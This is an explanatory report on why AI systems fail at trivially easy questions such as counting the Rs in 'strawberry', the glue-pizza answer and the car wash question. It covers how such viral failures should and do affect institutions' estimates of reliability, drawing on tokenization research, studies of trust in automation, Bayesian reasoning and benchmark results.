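# How vivid trivial failures affect institutions' judgments of AI reliability

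## What is a vivid trivial failure, and what does it mean to judge reliability?

A vivid trivial failure is an error by an AI system on a task almost anyone finds easy, striking enough that people remember it and pass it on. The best-known cases come from large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies now use the same kind of model for skilled work, including programming and research. The people who decide whether to buy, approve or withdraw such a tool may well have first heard of it through a joke about one of these errors.

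In August 2024, people shared and joked about screenshots in which ChatGPT said that "strawberry" has two Rs. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, collected several examples, including one in which the user spells the word out, counts three Rs and is told there are "still just two". The novelist John Scalzi reported that a different chatbot would agree to three after some coaching, then go back to the wrong number when asked again in the same conversation. One of the blog's readers, however, got correct counts for "raspberry" and "loganberry".

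Three months earlier, Google had just launched AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. The feature places a machine-written summary above search results. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024) reported that AI Overviews suggested using "non-toxic glue" to some people who searched for how to make cheese stick to pizza. Another summary stated that geologists recommend eating one rock per day.

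In the third case, from February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, even though he needed the car there to wash it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the story from Mastodon to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments. In one answer reproduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), the chatbot called the question trickier than it sounds, then recommended walking and gave mobility problems as the only reason to drive.

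These errors have different causes, but they spread for the same reasons. A reader needs no training to see what is wrong, and the question and answer fit in one screenshot. The error is also funny because it contrasts with everything else the system can do. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, writes that the answers that catch on have a "compact and absurd incongruity". A wrong growth rate on page forty of an AI-written budget forecast could do far more damage, but it would be unlikely to spread because few readers could spot the error in a screenshot.

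Almost anyone can recognise the error once somebody points it out, which is enough for a joke about it to spread, but fewer people avoid the error themselves. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the car wash question to 10,000 people through a survey platform, giving them two buttons and no further context. Only 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich, whose company sells access to AI models, had expected a much higher figure. Some of the other 28.5% were presumably clicking without much thought, but many people use chatbots that way too. The question is still human-easy in the sense that most people get it right, but by a smaller margin than the mockery implied.

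Viral errors also circulate without any count of the total answers given. The BBC remarked at the time that nobody knew how many searches Google's feature got right, because right answers are less funny to share. *AI Overviews*, Google's public explanation of the episode, says that practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. It also says that a very large number of the screenshots were fake, including some dangerous-looking answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. In Google's tests, it reports, the feature was about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes of text that its search engine displays from web pages. Google did not publish the accuracy rate. It did report content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure counts only answers that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise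 against the rules, and omits wrong answers that break no rule.

Sarkar adds a complication that applies to all three cases. Once a silly answer is famous, the people who type in the question already know the right answer and want the wrong one so that they can talk about it. A thousand screenshots of the strawberry answer may therefore come almost entirely from people checking a rumour rather than people who needed help counting letters.

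### Reliability belongs to a system on a task

Nobody could have worked out from the screenshots whether Google's feature was reliable in May 2024, and the question itself is incomplete. Reliability is the rate at which a given system does a stated kind of task acceptably under stated conditions. The question "Is AI reliable?" specifies no system, task, conditions or standard of acceptable work, and changing any of these can change the answer a great deal.

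An AI system's reliability can vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November by the company that makes ChatGPT, includes estimates of how often coding agents finish jobs for the company's researchers without a human stepping in. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a job over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for 1 August to 18 October. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. It was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The first rate is about three times the second, although both come from the same company and the same eleven weeks, and use the same definition of success. Both jobs are skilled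 work, and it is hard to see how anyone could have guessed the gap from how difficult they are for people.

Averaging such numbers into one score for "the agents" is misleading because the score also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a firm delegates only these two kinds of job. If nine tasks in ten are monitoring, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 79% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 74%. If nine in ten are serving code, it is about 30%. The firm could go from 30% to 74% by changing what it asks the agents to do, without any improvement in the agents.

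OpenAI's headline figure has this weakness. The estimated success rate for agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) concludes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The agents very probably improved, but the doubling alone doesn't show by how much.

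What counts as performing "acceptably" also depends on whether someone will check the work. OpenAI counted only successes without human intervention, which excludes a job that needed one small correction from an engineer. An agent that scores 25% on that measure might still be very useful to a team that reviews every line anyway, while a team that can't check the work should probably worry even if the score is 79%.

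The car wash question shows how conditions affect reliability when the task stays nearly fixed. Jo ran it 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no added instructions, and the model never recommended driving. With instructions to assume an expert role and to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, it recommended driving 17 times out of 20. With further background about the user and the car, it did so every time. This was a small pilot on a single question, but a jump from 0 to 17 out of 20 is not noise. Anyone quoting the model's reliability on this question therefore has to specify the instructions too.

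Two other tests of the same puzzle gave conflicting results for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compares the probabilities that each assigns to the two answers. Six models favoured walking on all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving on all six. Yet when Wunderlich ran GPT-OSS-120B ten times, it recommended driving once. The first test used a distance of 100 metres and measured probabilities directly; the second used 50 metres and collected written answers with a field for reasoning. Both results can be right because the conditions differed, but someone who had seen only one would form a confident opinion that was of little use in judging the model's reliability.

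Even with everything held constant, a model may answer the same question correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, so one answer doesn't show how often it is right. Wunderlich first asked 53 models the question once each, and 11 correctly recommended driving. When each model was asked ten more times, only five of those 11 were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, close to the human rate. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was wrong in all ten reruns. Its original correct answer was already suspect, because its reasoning concerned the pollution involved in producing food for a person who walks. An authentic screenshot of one answer could therefore mislead people about a model's reliability.

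### Trust, reliance and calibration

A person's trust in a system differs from their reliance on it, though everyday speech doesn't separate the two. Trust is the person's belief that the system will perform well. Reliance is what the person does, such as using the system, paying for it, or following its advice.

The distinction comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of that work, defines trust a little more strictly, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In its account, beliefs shape trust and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but circumstances affect whether the person does it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble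 than it's worth. Institutions have further constraints. A hospital may have no budget for a tool it thinks highly of, and a tax office may keep using one it thinks very little of because it has already paid for it through 2029. So even a well-designed experiment in which trust falls after a silly error does not show that anyone would stop using the system.

Calibration is the match between trust and the system's measured reliability. Overtrust is trust above what the reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, which is relying on automation where one should not, while undertrust tends to lead to disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have done the job. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley gave these two kinds of bad decision their usual names in 1997.

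Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The misuse occurred on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit the machines could have brought. Disuse like this is much less likely to make the news, because a missed benefit produces no accident to report.

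A person's trust in an AI product can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated, because it is too low for some tasks and too high for others. A manager who reads OpenAI's figures carelessly might expect the agents to succeed 52% of the time at everything, which is the midpoint of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. On an even mix of the two jobs, that expectation is correct overall, but it is 27 points too low for monitoring and 27 points too high for serving code. The manager will waste hours watching training runs that an agent could have watched, and will let through serving code that somebody should have checked.

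This manager lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting different functions of a system to different degrees. The idea also applies to the strawberry screenshot, which one of the posts collected by Language Log describes as "The screenshot I show everyone who tells me they're using AI for anything". The screenshot is good evidence about counting letters, but the person who posted it was applying it to every use of AI, and the dispute is over whether that step is justified. It may sometimes be, if the weakness behind the trivial error also affects the important task.

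Trust can also be specific in time, meaning that it rises and falls as the system's capability changes. This matters more for AI than it did for autopilots. If even half of the rise from 23% to 46% reflects better agents, an opinion that was accurate in March was out of date by October. A screenshot from August 2024 is still as funny as it was then, but it shows a model that has long had successors.

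Most of the people who make decisions for institutions will not have run the system themselves. Lee and See note that a person's initial trust can come from indirect experience, including gossip, and that reputation affects the trust of people who have had no direct contact with what they are judging. A viral failure is a form of gossip that comes with a picture. It plausibly reaches a procurement committee sooner than a table of success rates does, though this claim about how committees work needs evidence.

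### The claim under test

The claim is that institutions give vivid trivial failures too much weight or the wrong kind of weight. People who sell AI often complain about the first mistake, as when a ministry drops a good translation tool because a chatbot miscounted letters. The second is less obvious. For example, a buyer might ask a new product how many r's are in "strawberry", get the correct answer of three, and take this as a sign that the product is sound. The absence of the failure has then led the buyer to trust the product too much.

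There is a reasonable case that the effect is small, and Sarkar presents both sides. The entertainment value of silly answers may give them "disproportionate powers of persuasion", so that they shape opinion more than real uses of the technology do. But this view might "wildly overestimate" how far people are misled, since most can laugh at a screenshot and still recognise that it shows a narrow and sensational part of what AI does. Sarkar leans towards the second, more charitable view. However, the work is an essay in cultural theory and does not measure anyone's opinion, so it helps clarify the question but cannot settle it.

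The claim depends on three steps. First, people must lower (or raise) their trust after a vivid trivial failure by more than the failure justifies. Second, people with authority and professional advice must react this way too, not only volunteers in an online study. Third, the change in trust must alter what the institution does, despite the constraints of budgets, contracts and rules. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

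Strong confirmation would be a case in which an institution rejected or withdrew a system after a public embarrassment, even though tests on the institution's own task showed that the system worked as well as before and better than the alternative. Experiments could give people two systems with the same success rate, one that fails on easy questions and one that fails on hard ones. The results would add support if people avoided the first system even when the easy questions were irrelevant to the job. Evidence of overtrust would be a case in which an institution approved a system because it passed the famous trick questions, and the system then failed at its real work.

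It would count against the claim if officials turned out to follow measured performance and ignore the failures people joke about. It would also count against it if officials reacted strongly and were right to, because systems that fail at trivial questions also fail more often at the work officials need them to do. Timing alone doesn't show why an institution withdrew a system. If it did so a week after a humiliating screenshot, it may have panicked, or the screenshot may have prompted someone to run the tests that should have come before the purchase, and the system may have done badly on them.

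All of this assumes that somebody measured the system's reliability on the task that mattered. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether failures got "more weight than they deserve." In May 2024, Google did not publish its accuracy tests in full, so the public had pictures of the pizza error but not the complete results. An official who turned against AI Overviews that week may have overreacted or may have been about right, and studying the official's state of mind would not show which.

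## Why do capable AI systems fail at questions a child can answer?

The strawberry, pizza and car wash errors had different causes. ChatGPT miscounted letters partly because of how text is fed to the model. Google's AI Overviews repeated a joke that its search engine had found. The wrong car wash answers were based on the short distance and didn't account for the purpose of the trip. Anyone judging a tool needs to know which cause was involved, because each makes the tool less reliable for a different set of tasks.

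### Letters that arrive as numbers

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building the list, selects chunks based on how often they occur (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). A common word may therefore be a single token, while a rare one is split into several.

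*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows how the tokenizer of GPT-4, an earlier ChatGPT model, splits the word "strawberry". With nothing in front of it, the word becomes "str", "aw" and "berry", but in capitals after a single quotation mark, it becomes "'S", "TR", "AW", "B" and "ERRY". The paper's list of such variants uses 22 different tokens, and the model has to learn that all these sequences stand for the same word with the same spelling.

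GPT-4o, a later model, has a different list and receives the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" as the eight numbers 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830 and 30. The seventh, 101830, stands for "strawberry" and the space before it. The number doesn't show that the word has three Rs. The model uses it to look up an embedding, a long list of values learned in training. It can learn the spelling only from training text that happens to reveal it.

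Models do learn a lot of spelling this way. They are a bit like a person who hears the question instead of reading it, and who can't see the word but can recall how to spell it. If the model first writes out s, t, r, a, w and so on, each letter becomes a separate token in the text it processes next. It can then count the Rs among those tokens, instead of recalling the spelling and counting in a single step. This makes a right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the ChatGPT user who spelled out the word still got "two".

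Tokenization alone does not seem to explain why language models miscount letters. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested models on 500 English words. When asked how often a letter occurs in a word, GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and eight other models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell when Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and when they forced the tokenizer to pass each letter separately. Asking for reasoning before the answer brought GPT-4o close to 100%. Models specialised for programming failed when they answered directly, but solved the tasks perfectly when told to write a short program.

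Xu and Ma overstate their result when they conclude that they have refuted the tokenization explanation. A model trained on multi-letter chunks has had little practice with words split into single letters, so its failure to benefit from the split doesn't show how it would have done if it had trained on letters from the start. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) raise the related objection that adding characters between the letters lengthens the input and makes it unlike the text the model learned from.

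Rabe and colleagues tested more directly whether models miscount letters because they lack information about spelling. They trained pairs of small models from scratch on the same data in the same order, and gave one of each pair extra information about how every token is spelt. In the largest pair, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. Missing spelling information therefore causes some of the errors. But the model that had this information still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong, so it must have some other problem too.

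Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for that other problem inside models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models had to give the count immediately, and most did little better than chance. Several answered "1" nearly every time. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could often identify the correct count. Some components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer. This may not hold for a large model that can work through the count before answering, but it fits Xu and Ma's finding that the information can be present in a model and still not reach an immediate answer.

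How much tokenization contributes to these failures depends on the task. Across seven models, Uzan and Pinter found almost no correlation between the number of tokens in a word and whether the model counts a letter in it correctly (−0.05 on average). Accuracy correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the number of times the letter occurs (−0.31). The models were much worse at finding where a letter first appears than at counting, with average accuracy of 44% against 77%. In the position task, they did worse when the letter was inside a long token, as one would expect if tokens obscure position.

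*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect on a different task, counting the characters in a word. With reasoning switched off, the open models tested were right on 97.7% of English words that form one token and 46.2% of those that form six or more. Words with six or more tokens are also long, so this drop reflects both length and tokenization. A cleaner comparison used random strings of the same lengths as the English words, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters each instead of 3.2. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference, so unfamiliar words can't be the main problem. However, another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

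### A joke in the search results

The glue advice has a different cause from errors involving letters. In AI Overviews, a search engine retrieves web pages and a language model writes a summary based on them. The summary told people to mix in "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue", according to The Star's *Glue on pizza?* (2024). 404 Media traced the idea to an 11-year-old Reddit post about putting glue on pizza.

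Google attributed such answers to sarcastic or trolling posts in discussion forums, which it otherwise values for first-hand information. The rock-eating answer arose from what the company calls a data void, a topic with little serious material. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, but a geological software provider's website had republished a satirical piece on the subject. The summary drew on that page and linked to it.

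A child knows that glue isn't food, and a language model can usually produce that fact when asked. One plausible reason the summary still included the suggestion is that a summariser's job is to report what the pages contain, so it may repeat a claim that the same model would reject if asked directly. The summary also leaves out the username and the surrounding replies, which would probably show someone reading the original thread that the poster was joking. Without that context, the same words look like cooking advice when they appear in a box at the top of a search page.

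Correcting this kind of error means changing what the system retrieves or when it answers, which can take a while. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared, weeks after the jokes began. It also cited an estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge that AI Overviews had fallen from 84% of searches to 15%. Google disputed those figures, saying BrightEdge's sample of searches was unrepresentative. If the share did fall, though, part of the remedy was to show fewer summaries.

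### A short distance and a missing car

Most walk-or-drive questions depend on distance, and 50 metres strongly favours walking. The car wash question also has the unstated requirement that the car get there. The models' answers show that distance usually outweighed this requirement. In Wunderlich's ten repeat runs, 33 of the 53 models never chose driving, and only five chose it every time. Models that recommended walking typically said that such a short walk is efficient and saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

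Wunderlich also recommends giving models better context, which is one of the services that Opper, the company behind the test, sells. Opper therefore has an interest in showing that models fail without help. The test also forced a choice between "drive" and "walk", so a model could not ask a question or give a conditional answer. But that format didn't cause the failure, because the chatbots in the original post and the model that Jo tested could write anything and still recommended walking. The people in Opper's comparison had the same two options, and only seven of the 53 models beat their 71.5%.

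The models don't seem to lack the relevant fact. When Jo followed the wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself 95% of the time, although that question points to the answer. Comparing two other kinds of help is more informative. The model answered correctly in only 6 of 20 runs when told that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, but in 17 of 20 when instructed to set out the situation and task first. In all 17, the stated task was mainly about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about getting the person there. A language model generates each token from the text so far, so a sentence about moving the car makes "drive" a likely continuation.

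This remedy is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) retests it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions worked in all 100 runs on their own. When they were placed inside two long prompts like those in commercial products, they worked in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

The most precise evidence comes from *The Model Says Walk*, first released in March 2026. Its experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. For each distance *d*, the researchers calculated a score from the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers:

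score(*d*) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. A model that treated the car's presence as a strict requirement would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. None of the seven models showed that flat pattern. Instead, the results came close to

car wash score(*d*) ≈ coffee score(*d*) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative number. The need for the car pushes the score towards driving, but only by a certain amount, and a short enough distance can outweigh it.

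At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. The requirement had an effect, but a score of 4.9 still means odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of walking. The model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that passed this test, followed the same pattern. It barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a modest shift towards driving was enough for it to answer "drive" for the car wash. It answered correctly without treating the requirement as strict.

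### Newer models and famous questions

*The Model Says Walk* also includes a July 2026 test of ten models on 100 pairs of everyday questions. A small edit between the two questions in each pair, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reverses the sensible answer. Sixteen of the pairs resemble the car wash question in that an object has to be at the destination. When this requirement applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right action every time, while GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. One question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models recommended driving in only 46% of their answers.

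In the second half of each pair, where the edit removed the requirement, the models made the opposite mistake, acting as if it still applied in 12% to 39% of their answers. Human raters did so about 10% of the time, but this somewhat understates their error rate because the same ratings had determined which questions to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the requirements applied but was wrong 18% of the time when they didn't, so some of its success may come from leaning towards the cautious option.

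Later models did worse on a harder test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, from July 2026, introduces 1,145 requests that contain an impossible step, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, among distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. The researchers had rewritten questions that were too easy for a strong model and kept the ones that made it fail, so these figures aren't an estimate of how often such errors happen in ordinary use. On 21.7% of the requests, GPT-5.5 pointed out the impossible step and went along with it anyway, which shows that spotting a problem doesn't always prevent the error. Neither of these July tests covers the models released in autumn 2026, which may do considerably better.

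Models tend to stop failing a question once it becomes famous. In *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky says people can no longer reproduce the car wash failure because the example is on Reddit and has "been learned". Her colleague Chris Hay says the failures came mostly from small models or from larger ones with their reasoning mode off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this explanation, since one of the five models with a perfect record was the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The tyre question also shows that a model can learn the famous example and still fail similar questions.

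The strawberry question has a similar history. Rabe and colleagues report that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered it correctly when asked directly, but slight changes could still produce errors. For example, misspelling the word with an extra R and adding a stray parenthesis made Google's Gemini miscount. The researchers say such examples were easy to find, but they show only a selection, so it is unknown how often the models fail.

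They also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this exact question. That is plausible, but a model could also have learned the answer from the thousands of web pages that discuss the question. Without the training records, outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate fix from an accidental one.

Training a model on a narrow task can raise its score on that task without fixing the general weakness. When Xu and Ma trained the open model Llama 3 to count a given letter in a word, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 64.4% at giving the length of a word and from 57.8% to 35.0% at counting the distinct letters in a word. A buyer who tries only the famous letter-counting question could overestimate the model's reliability.

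### Which tasks share each cause

Tokenization can cause errors in tasks that depend on exact characters, such as changing one character in a long part number, keeping text within a character limit, or copying whatever stands between two positions in a file. Larni and colleagues tested the last of these on documents of a few hundred words, and the best model got only 6.75% exactly right. When models had to count the single-character edits that separate two strings, one reached 89% and no other got above 43%. Several of the same models did very well at checking whether a word contains a given letter, so even "spelling" is too broad a category for predicting errors.

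Reasoning first often helps with these tasks, but not always. In that test, Qwen3.6-27B's score for recognising palindromes fell from 95.2% to 88.6% with reasoning switched on. For exact edits, having the model write and run a short program is usually safer, since ordinary software handles characters directly.

Bad source text can affect any system that answers from documents it retrieves. A company assistant that finds an obsolete travel policy may repeat it fluently. A model better at spelling or planning won't necessarily detect that the policy has expired, so somebody has to check the documents as well as the model. The risk is probably highest for unusual questions, where the search may return only one poor document.

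The car wash error is of a kind that can arise in advice and planning when an option's obvious appeal hides a condition it doesn't meet. *The Model Says Walk* gives the examples of a nearby pharmacy that can't fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that can't certify a document. In its broader test of 14 models, accuracy averaged 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination and between 82% and 93% for other kinds of hidden condition. Across 19 scenarios, accuracy also rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue was worded less strongly, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of "literally 50 meters".

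Stating the condition outright helps the models that tend to miss it. General instructions are less dependable, despite Jo's large improvement on a single question. On the paired questions, the researchers tested three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, and break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small.

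## How far should one such failure change an estimate of reliability?

Suppose a buyer watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word. How much this should change the buyer's estimate of how well it summarises contracts depends on how much more often unreliable summarisers miscount letters than reliable ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, uses that comparison to calculate how far the estimate should move. Comparing the buyer's actual revision with the calculated one shows whether the buyer overreacted or underreacted.

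### The miscounted letters

In odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For a tool that is either unreliable or reliable, the likelihood ratio is

P(evidence if unreliable) ÷ P(evidence if reliable)

where P stands for probability. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and the odds should not move. If the ratio is far above 1, the evidence is diagnostic of unreliability.

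Suppose the buyer wants a tool that summarises documents. They think it makes a serious mistake on either 2% or 10% of documents and consider the two rates equally likely, so the odds that the true rate is 10% are 1 to 1. Then the tool miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

If both versions would miscount equally often, the ratio is 1 and the buyer should still put the probability of the worse version at 50%. Equal rates are a reasonable assumption when the miscount comes largely from tokenization, which affects both versions alike and has little to do with leaving a clause out of a summary. If the buyer wrongly thinks the worse version is ten times as likely to miscount, the odds become 10 to 1. Even a correct use of Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the worse version to 10/11, or 91%, because the ratio is wrong.

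Next, the buyer tries the tool on 100 of their own documents and finds mistakes in 3. The evidence from this test is

(0.02³ × 0.98⁹⁷) ÷ (0.10³ × 0.90⁹⁷) ≈ 31

in favour of the 2% version. The odds of the worse version drop from 10 to 1 to 10 to 31, which is a probability of about 24%. A second buyer who ignored the miscount and ran the same test would be at 1 to 31, or 3%.

Averaging over the two versions, the first buyer now expects mistakes in about 4% of documents and the second in about 2.3%. If their firm's rule is to buy anything below 3%, they will disagree about the purchase even though they saw the same test results.

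Still, the miscount is easy to correct. Each correct summary favours the better version by a factor of 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, so 27 more correct summaries in a row would cancel the false factor of ten. The error does far more harm to a buyer who sees the joke, moves their estimate to 91% and never runs a test.

### What a screenshot adds

We have assumed so far that the buyer saw the failure firsthand. Most people instead see a screenshot that someone else chose to post, and that choice changes the likelihood ratio.

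A service that gives a million answers a day will produce about ten absurd ones daily if 1 in 100,000 is absurd, and about a thousand if 1 in 1,000 is. The service has a 99.995% chance of giving at least one absurd answer on a given day at the lower rate, and an even higher chance at the higher rate. If people post a fair share of what they find, a screenshot will almost certainly appear that day at either rate. The existence of a screenshot is therefore almost no help in telling which rate the service has, even though one is a hundred times the other.

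If a buyer instead asks the service one ordinary question and gets an absurd answer, the same two rates give a likelihood ratio of 100. A mistake can therefore be strong evidence when a buyer finds it in their own randomly chosen work, even if the same mistake would be nearly worthless as evidence in a news feed.

In principle, the number of screenshots is informative, even though the existence of one isn't. If users post one in every hundred absurd answers, the better service produces a new screenshot every ten days and the worse one produces ten a day. But outsiders don't know what share users post, and people trying out a famous question add to the count.

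Researchers at Google built a test that deliberately imitates this selection. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from failures that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions that met what they call "virality criteria". Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong during development. The finished test has 544 questions, many about pictures, in 136 groups of four close variants.

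The researchers chose questions that trip models up, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They do show that even a model that usually answers such questions correctly can produce a viral failure. The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each group, and that figure is inflated because the researchers had discarded questions that fewer than three of four people solved.

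A model that is highly accurate on a single try can still give wrong answers that people screenshot. When Kelly and colleagues asked each of the four variants four times, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all sixteen answers right in 92.4% of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on a single try but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure. With millions of people asking, some will get a wrong answer from either model.

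### When the failure has a cause that matters

Trivial failures can still be useful evidence. If every summary from the summarising tool had to reproduce long reference codes exactly, the weakness that makes the tool miscount letters might also make it corrupt the codes. The worse version could then in fact be ten times more likely to miscount, and 91% would be the correct estimate after the strawberry answer. After the 100-document test, 24% would be correct too, and the colleague who dismissed the miscount and arrived at 3% would be the one with the distorted judgment.

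The glue pizza answer is arguably diagnostic in this way. A system that answers from retrieved web pages has to avoid passing on jokes as advice, so the error was a failure at a core part of its job. An official considering a similar system to answer the public's questions had good reason to worry.

Kelly and colleagues measured whether a weakness exposed by one question extends even to other variants of that question. They report an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if failing one variant doesn't help predict the results on the others and 1 if a model passes or fails all of them together. Among the top 12 models, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20. In 61% to 85% of the groups where one of these models failed at all, it failed only one of the four variants.

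The researchers call this weak prediction, which is fair, but it is not negligible. If a model fails a proportion *p* of questions and the correlation is *r*, then the chance that it fails a second variant after failing the first is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

If a model fails 6% of questions, one failure raises its expected failure rate on a near copy of that question to about 15% if results on the two questions have a correlation of 0.1, and to about 25% if the correlation is 0.2. These rates are about two and a half and four times the original, but the model will still probably pass the near copy. A buyer's real task usually has much less in common with the viral question than a near copy does, so the failure should normally change the estimate for that task less.

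Some failures reflect the question more than the model. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three variants together had only 11 failed attempts. If nearly all models, strong and weak, fail a question, failing it does little to tell them apart, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however silly the answer looks.

The evidence is patchier on whether performance on one task predicts performance on a very different one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether models that do well on popular tests of common sense also do well on eight tasks that call for similar unstated knowledge. The study used 23 open-weight models and controlled for each model's size and general ability. The common-sense scores most consistently helped predict performance on two tasks: working out what a character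 falsely believes, and judging whether the events in a story are physically plausible. They were of little use for sarcasm. The models are fairly old and small, and one task had only 31 items, so the details may not hold up. But the results count against treating common sense as a single quantity that a model either has or lacks, which is roughly what people do when they take the car wash answer as proof that a chatbot can't be trusted with a legal brief.

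### The Potemkin argument

Even if a trivial failure has no cause in common with the buyer's task, it could show that the tool's high test scores mean less than the buyer thought. Much of the case for using AI in skilled work rests on exams designed for people, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out when such exams are valid for a machine.

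Exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. A person who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, *f*\* is the correct interpretation, and *F*ₕ is the limited set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that anyone who answers them all correctly, and whose interpretation is in *F*ₕ, must hold *f*\*. An exam made of keystone questions can therefore be short and still show that a person understands the concept.

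If language models can interpret a concept in the same ways people can, and no others, the exam works on them too. But a model that also has misunderstandings no person would have can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

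On this view, a trivial failure casts doubt on everything the buyer inferred from exams. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable. A user who sees it solve multivariable problems will reasonably but wrongly trust it with single-variable ones. A single absurd failure on those simpler problems would be the best clue that this inference was unsafe.

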